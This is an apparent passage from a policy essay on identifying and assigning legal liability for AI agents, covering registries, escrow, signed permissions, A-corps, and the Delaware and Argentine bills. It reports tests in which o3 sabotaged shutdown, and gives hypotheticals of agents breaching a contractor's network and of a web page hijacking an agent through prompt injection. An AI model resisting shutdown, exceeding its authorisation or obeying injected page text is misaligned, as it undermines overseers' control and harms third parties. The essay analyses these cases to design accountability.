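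People who use hosted agents have already lost some of this privacy. The deployer has Maria's name, her instructions and usually a log of what her agent did, and police can already seek those with a warrant or subpoena. An identifier would add a way to find the right deployer. The change would be bigger for people who run an open-weight model at home, because a registry that required their names would create a record that doesn't exist now. Some of them run the model at home precisely so that no company has a log.

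Hadfield and colleagues propose escrow with a neutral third party. Two organizations could also each hold half of a secret, so that neither could identify Maria alone. If thieves had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking into each organization in a given year, they would have a 0.01 percent chance of getting both halves that year. The risks wouldn't be independent if both organizations used the same faulty software, and one government could still order both to hand over their halves.

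In 1993 the US government tried to introduce escrow for encrypted telephones with the Clipper chip. Two federal agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could have combined them. Many people distrusted the plan because both agencies belonged to the government that wanted to listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the data police needed to find the right key and still make encrypted calls. The government later abandoned the chip. Escrow for agents would be less worrying because it would reveal names, not conversations. But it could fail in the same way, with criminals avoiding the system while honest users bear the risk to their privacy.

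Requiring a court order would address the weakness in Johnson County, where the officer in effect approved his own search by typing a reason. A judge would have to see some evidence first, and could limit the order to one identifier. Getting an order takes time, so a registry would need an exception for emergencies, and officers would be tempted to use it for ordinary cases. The registry could reduce that temptation by telling a judge about each emergency request within a day or two, and telling the user once the case allowed it. Court orders protect users less in countries where the courts do what the government wants, and a worldwide registry would receive orders from those countries.

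Short retention protects people from every kind of misuse, because nobody can steal or demand a deleted record. New Hampshire requires police to delete plate readings within three minutes unless they match a wanted car. Its police can still catch a stolen car as it passes but can't search later for cars that were near a burglary. For agents, the right period depends on how late people discover harm. Anthropic found one of its test incidents about seven months afterwards. If that agent had belonged to a customer, a registry that deleted names after 30 days could not have identified the customer. A year would have covered all the incidents described earlier whose timing is known. That is far shorter than the 20 years that ATF considers for guns, but a gun sold in 1998 can still fire, and most identifiers for agents will go out of use long before they are that old.

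Chan and colleagues would limit the use of identifiers by starting with agents that move large sums or contact people. In Maria's week, the search engine and the pharmacy would then receive no identifier. The clinic might receive one because her agent sent it a message, and that is the visit she would most want to keep private. So a rule that requires identifiers whenever an agent contacts people is too broad. A law could exempt messages to doctors, lawyers and journalists, or apply only to agents that send thousands of messages a day.

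Payments are an easier place to start requiring agents to identify themselves, since banks already have to know their customers and an agent's identifier would add little to the information they hold. But a legislature could later extend the rule to searches or messages with a short amendment, though that would be harder if the registry had never been built to record them.

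## What counts as one agent, and who answers for it?

Each registry entry has to refer to something, however little the registry stores about Maria's agent. A pistol is legally the same gun after its owner replaces the barrel and grip, and a car keeps its VIN after it gets a new engine and new paint. An agent's work may be spread across many copies and several companies' models, so it is harder to say which of them an entry covers.

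*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes thin identity, which ties an agent's act to a human who can answer for it, from thick identity, which separates one agent from another so that a court or a website can act against the one that misbehaved. The paper counts several instances as one agent if they behave as though they share a coherent set of goals, even if they run on different models.

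They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the line between one agent and two matters. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never stop Betty. If each twin is as happy about the other's success as her own, Anna will gladly take the blame, and a court would have to punish both. Two instances of an agent could resemble either pair of twins, and a website can't tell which from the names on their requests.

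### One instruction, dozens of instances

In another of their examples, set in 2030, the Claude app offers to speed up a user's slow internet connection, and the user taps "Yes." Three months later, FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The table simplifies the story and shows what an identifier could attach to at each step.

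| Step | What an identifier could attach to | What it might miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user accepts the offer | The user's account and the first Claude instance | A guest may have tapped "Yes" |
| The instance starts 17 copies | The whole group, or each copy with a link to the first | A shared identifier can't show which copy acted; with separate ones, a block on one copy leaves the rest running |
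| Some copies consult a service built on GPT-7 | The service's account with the model's developer | The developer may see only the service, not the user behind the question |
| Small open-weight Qwen agents examine nearby networks | The computer they run on, or a permission that Claude gave them | They shut down afterwards, perhaps without leaving logs |
| The Qwen agents consult MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service | The company that runs MeshBoost | The advice may come from data that an unknown user supplied |
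| An agent calling itself Claude approves the route through other people's networks | The key that signed the approval | Without a signature, anyone could have used the name |

The approval in the last row is the most useful thing to label, because it led to the harm. Arbel and colleagues would give the first instance a master key for issuing limited permissions to the others. One copy could inspect the network settings but not change them, and another could spend up to $100. Each permission would carry a signature, so investigators could trace a disputed approval to the user without deciding how many agents had taken part. They could do this even though the Qwen agents no longer existed, as long as somebody had kept the records.

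A chain of signed permissions works much better for purchases than for break-ins. A bank can refuse a payment that lacks a valid permission, but a router with a factory-set password lets in anyone who types it. An agent that breaks into a network has no reason to sign what it does. MeshBoost is also outside the chain, since it gave advice and never needed Claude's permission.

Finding the user requires only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues also want thick identity, because they expect agents to do harm that no human could reasonably have prevented. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law can punish the employee, whether or not Walmart was also at fault. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to punish agents in a similar way, by taking away money or computing power that the agents need for their goals.

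It is not clear what an agent would count as its own loss. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. Shutting down one of many copies may therefore be a weak sanction. But small changes in the instructions also changed how often o3 resisted, so the tests are a poor guide to how an agent would respond to a fine.

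### Starting again under a new name

A website can protect itself without punishing anyone by remembering who has behaved badly, but only if people can't freely change names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, models strangers who meet repeatedly and can either cooperate or cheat. Cheats can always return under a new name, but the community can still keep most people honest by treating every newcomer badly until they have behaved well for a while. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better as long as people can freely change names.

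Suppose an agent can make $100 by taking a buyer's money and sending nothing, and the buyer always finds out. If buyers treat new sellers like established ones, the agent can cheat under a new name every time. If new sellers have to accept $10 less on each of their first 15 sales, a new name costs $150 and cheating no longer pays. But 1,000 honest new sellers would lose a total of $150,000 because others might cheat.

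Charging for names has the same drawback. Friedman and Resnick's other solution is to give each person one pseudonym that they can't replace. An intermediary issues the pseudonyms, using cryptography to avoid learning which one belongs to whom. An agent registry could similarly give Maria one identifier for each ticket seller, which she would have to keep no matter how many agents she started. A seller could then ban her without knowing her name.

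Traffic law puts penalty points on the driver's license for much the same reason. A reckless driver can buy another car, but the points stay on the license. The equivalent for agents would be a record attached to the principal, although a principal who can form companies cheaply could still start again under a new one.

### Who answers for a car or a gun?

A record that leads to the right person is useful only if the law gives that person some duty. If a speed camera in New York City photographs a speeding car, the owner owes $50 no matter who was driving, but gets no points on their license. The city doesn't have to identify the driver, and the penalty is low enough that charging the wrong person does little harm. An owner can avoid the fine by showing that the car was stolen at the time.

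Britain instead requires a vehicle's keeper to name the driver. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a keeper who doesn't answer can get six penalty points and a fine of up to £1,000, unless they could not have found out who was driving with reasonable diligence. An ordinary speeding offense typically brings three points, so staying silent usually brings a heavier penalty than the speeding would. Two motorists argued that the duty forced them to incriminate themselves, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected their case in 2007.

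US states differ on whether a vehicle's owner must also pay for injuries caused while someone else was driving. New York makes owners pay if someone driving with their permission was careless. In 2005 Congress exempted car rental companies from such laws unless the company itself was negligent or committed a crime.

Gun law is stricter with buyers who lie than with the businesses that made and sold the gun. Buyers must state on a federal form that the gun is for themselves. In 2014 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Bruce Abramski, a former police officer who had bought a pistol for his uncle, even though the uncle could legally own one. In 2022 Congress created a separate crime of buying a gun for someone who can't legally have it or who plans a serious crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

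The 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes other people commit with their guns. In June 2025 the Supreme Court relied on it to stop Mexico's suit against American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The Act has exceptions, including one for suits against sellers who knowingly break sales or marketing laws. Families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and Remington's insurers agreed in 2022 to pay $73 million. Still, a gun trace usually leads through several businesses that the victim can't sue.

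### Dividing responsibility for an agent

The user of an AI agent is in roughly the position of a car's keeper. Small fixed penalties would suit minor nuisances, such as an agent that ignores a website's request limit. If an agent does serious harm that its user didn't intend, the user should pay only if they were careless, because a person who delegates a task can't check every step. If a company's 200 employees share one account, the company should have to say who gave the instruction, just as a car's keeper in Britain must name the driver.

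A deployer is like a car rental company, except that it can monitor everything a customer's agent does and stop it. It should have to keep logs, identify the customer when a court orders it to, and halt an agent after a credible complaint. Because it keeps that much control, immunity like the gun industry's would be inappropriate.

The comparison with gun makers works better for a developer that only releases an open-weight model. Such a developer can't see or stop a criminal who uses the model, though it should still answer for defects. A developer that runs its own agents is like both the registered keeper and the driver of a car. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the Hugging Face intrusion. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled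 the public about safety, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026).

Responsibility is hardest to assign when an agent is hijacked. Suppose a malicious web page makes Maria's agent flood a small shop with fake orders. The attacker should pay, but nobody can find them. Maria never saw the page. Her deployer could easily have limited every agent to 20 orders an hour, and making the deployer pay would give it a reason to add that limit. If the deployer had offered the limit and Maria had switched it off, she should bear some of the loss.

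When someone deliberately fires a gun in a crime, the 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act treats that person as the only legal cause of the injury, even in a lawsuit over a defect in the gun. A similar law for AI could excuse a deployer whose agents obeyed any web page they read, because the attacker gave the last instruction.

Companies can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software either. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. They also argue that calling an agent unpredictable doesn't excuse its deployer. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a deployer should foresee that kind of harm even if it can't predict the details.

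Strict liability, which would make deployers pay even when they were careful, is less settled. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies with no practical way to manage or insure that risk would avoid using agents. That is a real drawback, but a stranger whose network an agent breaks into can do even less to manage the risk.

### Companies run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both identity problems with an "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and public keys. Anything signed with an A-corp's key would count as the A-corp's act, even if a minor sub-agent had ignored its instructions.

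That rule would give the AI in charge a reason to share its key only with instances whose goals match its own. A-corps that chose badly would lose their money and could no longer buy computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals, so nobody would have to work out how to count the instances inside. Nobody has tested this prediction, which is borrowed from the economics of ordinary firms, and an agent with only an hour's work to do may not care whether the company survives afterward.

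They think registration should eventually be compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, and that businesses should have to check it. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance and health care. With tiers like these, a user whose agent only reads the news wouldn't have to register it. But an agent that needs a license to move $50,000 could start 500 instances and have each move $100, so any threshold must apply to the principal's total across all instances.

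Blycha and colleagues would register agents without making them companies. Under their scheme, an agent is a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company, much as a car is tied to its keeper. The scheme therefore avoids creating a new company for an owner to hide behind. A machine-readable legal document sets the limits of the agent's authority, and software checks each act against that document and the relevant law as the agent works. The responsible party could also revoke the agent's authority. However, the paper lists participants outside the scheme as a limitation, and an intruder's agent would most likely be one of them. The paper also leaves testing for future work.

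Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is considering something close to an A-corp. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill dated June 2, would create the "artificial intelligence company," or AIC. Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects the bill to be introduced next year. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), by the founder of Norm Ai and Delaware's secretary of state, argues that a legal identity would give people a defined entity to hold responsible and seek damages from.

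Under the draft, each AIC would have a single member, who would own it, and an AI agent, which would manage it. During a trial lasting up to 24 months, the AIC would have to give its owner's name, contact details and registration number to other parties before dealing with them. The law would presume that the agent intended its acts and their foreseeable consequences, so a victim would not have to prove intent. The agent would have to document every action in a signed record, and the owner would have to keep records for at least two years after leaving the trial.

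These rules would make an AIC easy to trace for anyone who did business with it. They would help a stranger less, because an agent that breaks into someone's network wouldn't give its registration number. The number also identifies the company, not the individual instance, so 10,000 instances could share it.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the plan wrote it with the founder of the firm building it. That matters more because the draft would make the secretary of state chair of the committee that approves applicants, and nobody could appeal the committee's decisions.

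Argentina's government has gone further by sending its bill to Congress, where it was still under consideration in August, according to Hadfield and colleagues. Article 14 of the draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), covers companies that use autonomous software or AI agents and need no human staff for their ordinary operations. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name. It would pay for any harm its agents caused out of its own assets, but the article sets no minimum capital.

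President Javier Milei has described a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders would be optional, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. The draft law requires at least one member, but that member can be another company, so there may be several companies between the corporation and the nearest human. The company register would be public and free to search. The draft also bans hidden partners and people who lend their names, and gives them unlimited liability, but investigators would have to identify them before anyone could hold them liable.

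La Nación (2026) reported that the historian Yuval Harari responded with an article titled "We must not grant legal personhood to AI agents." Strictly speaking, Article 14 makes the company responsible and gives the agent no separate personhood. That distinction matters little if no human runs the company and nobody can find its owner. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies, but its title includes human responsibility and it has rules on identifying the real owners.

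### When the company can't pay

Even when investigators can trace a company run by an agent to its owner, the company can still protect the owner from paying for the damage. Suppose the company has $80,000 and its agent causes $1 million in damage. The victim can take the $80,000. Under Delaware's draft, the owner would generally owe nothing more if the company had adequate capital at the time. Someone who ran the same agent in their own name might owe the full $1 million.

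The draft requires an AIC to hold a minimum sum set by the secretary of state and to have enough capital for its type of business, and the owner must add money if it falls short. A court might decide that $80,000 was too little for a risky business. Owners would also be liable for fraud, for willfully breaking the law, or for letting the company do business they should have known was outside its stated purpose. Argentina's draft would let a court disregard the company if someone used it to break the law or defeat other people's rights, even without proof of fraudulent intent.

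Critics doubt such safeguards are enough. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because he thinks they would be useful mostly for crime. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that people could escape liability by shifting it to an agent, and note that existing law can already hold people and companies responsible for what their agents do.

Arbel and colleagues reply that owners with limited liability can still lose whatever they have invested, and that courts can already reach the personal assets of owners who give a company too little money or use it for fraud. They argue that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented deters nothing. They are willing to make owners pay more if experience shows that owners should.

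Their point about deterrence is only partly right, because an owner who can't control each act still decides whether to start the business and how many agents to run. An owner who keeps the profits from 10,000 agents but pays for only a fraction of the damage has a reason to run too many. The victim, who couldn't have prevented the harm either, bears the rest of the loss.

Vehicle law handles that problem better than company law does. Britain has required drivers to carry insurance for injuries to other people since the 1930s. In 1946 insurers set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau to compensate victims of uninsured drivers, and it later began paying victims of untraced hit-and-run drivers too. Insured motorists fund it through their premiums.

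A similar rule could require insurance for agents that handle money or run businesses, with a levy on premiums to pay victims when a trace fails. Insurers would need to know which company ran an agent and how many instances it had, so they would have their own reason to demand accurate records. People running open-weight models at home might never buy a policy, but the levy could still pay their victims.
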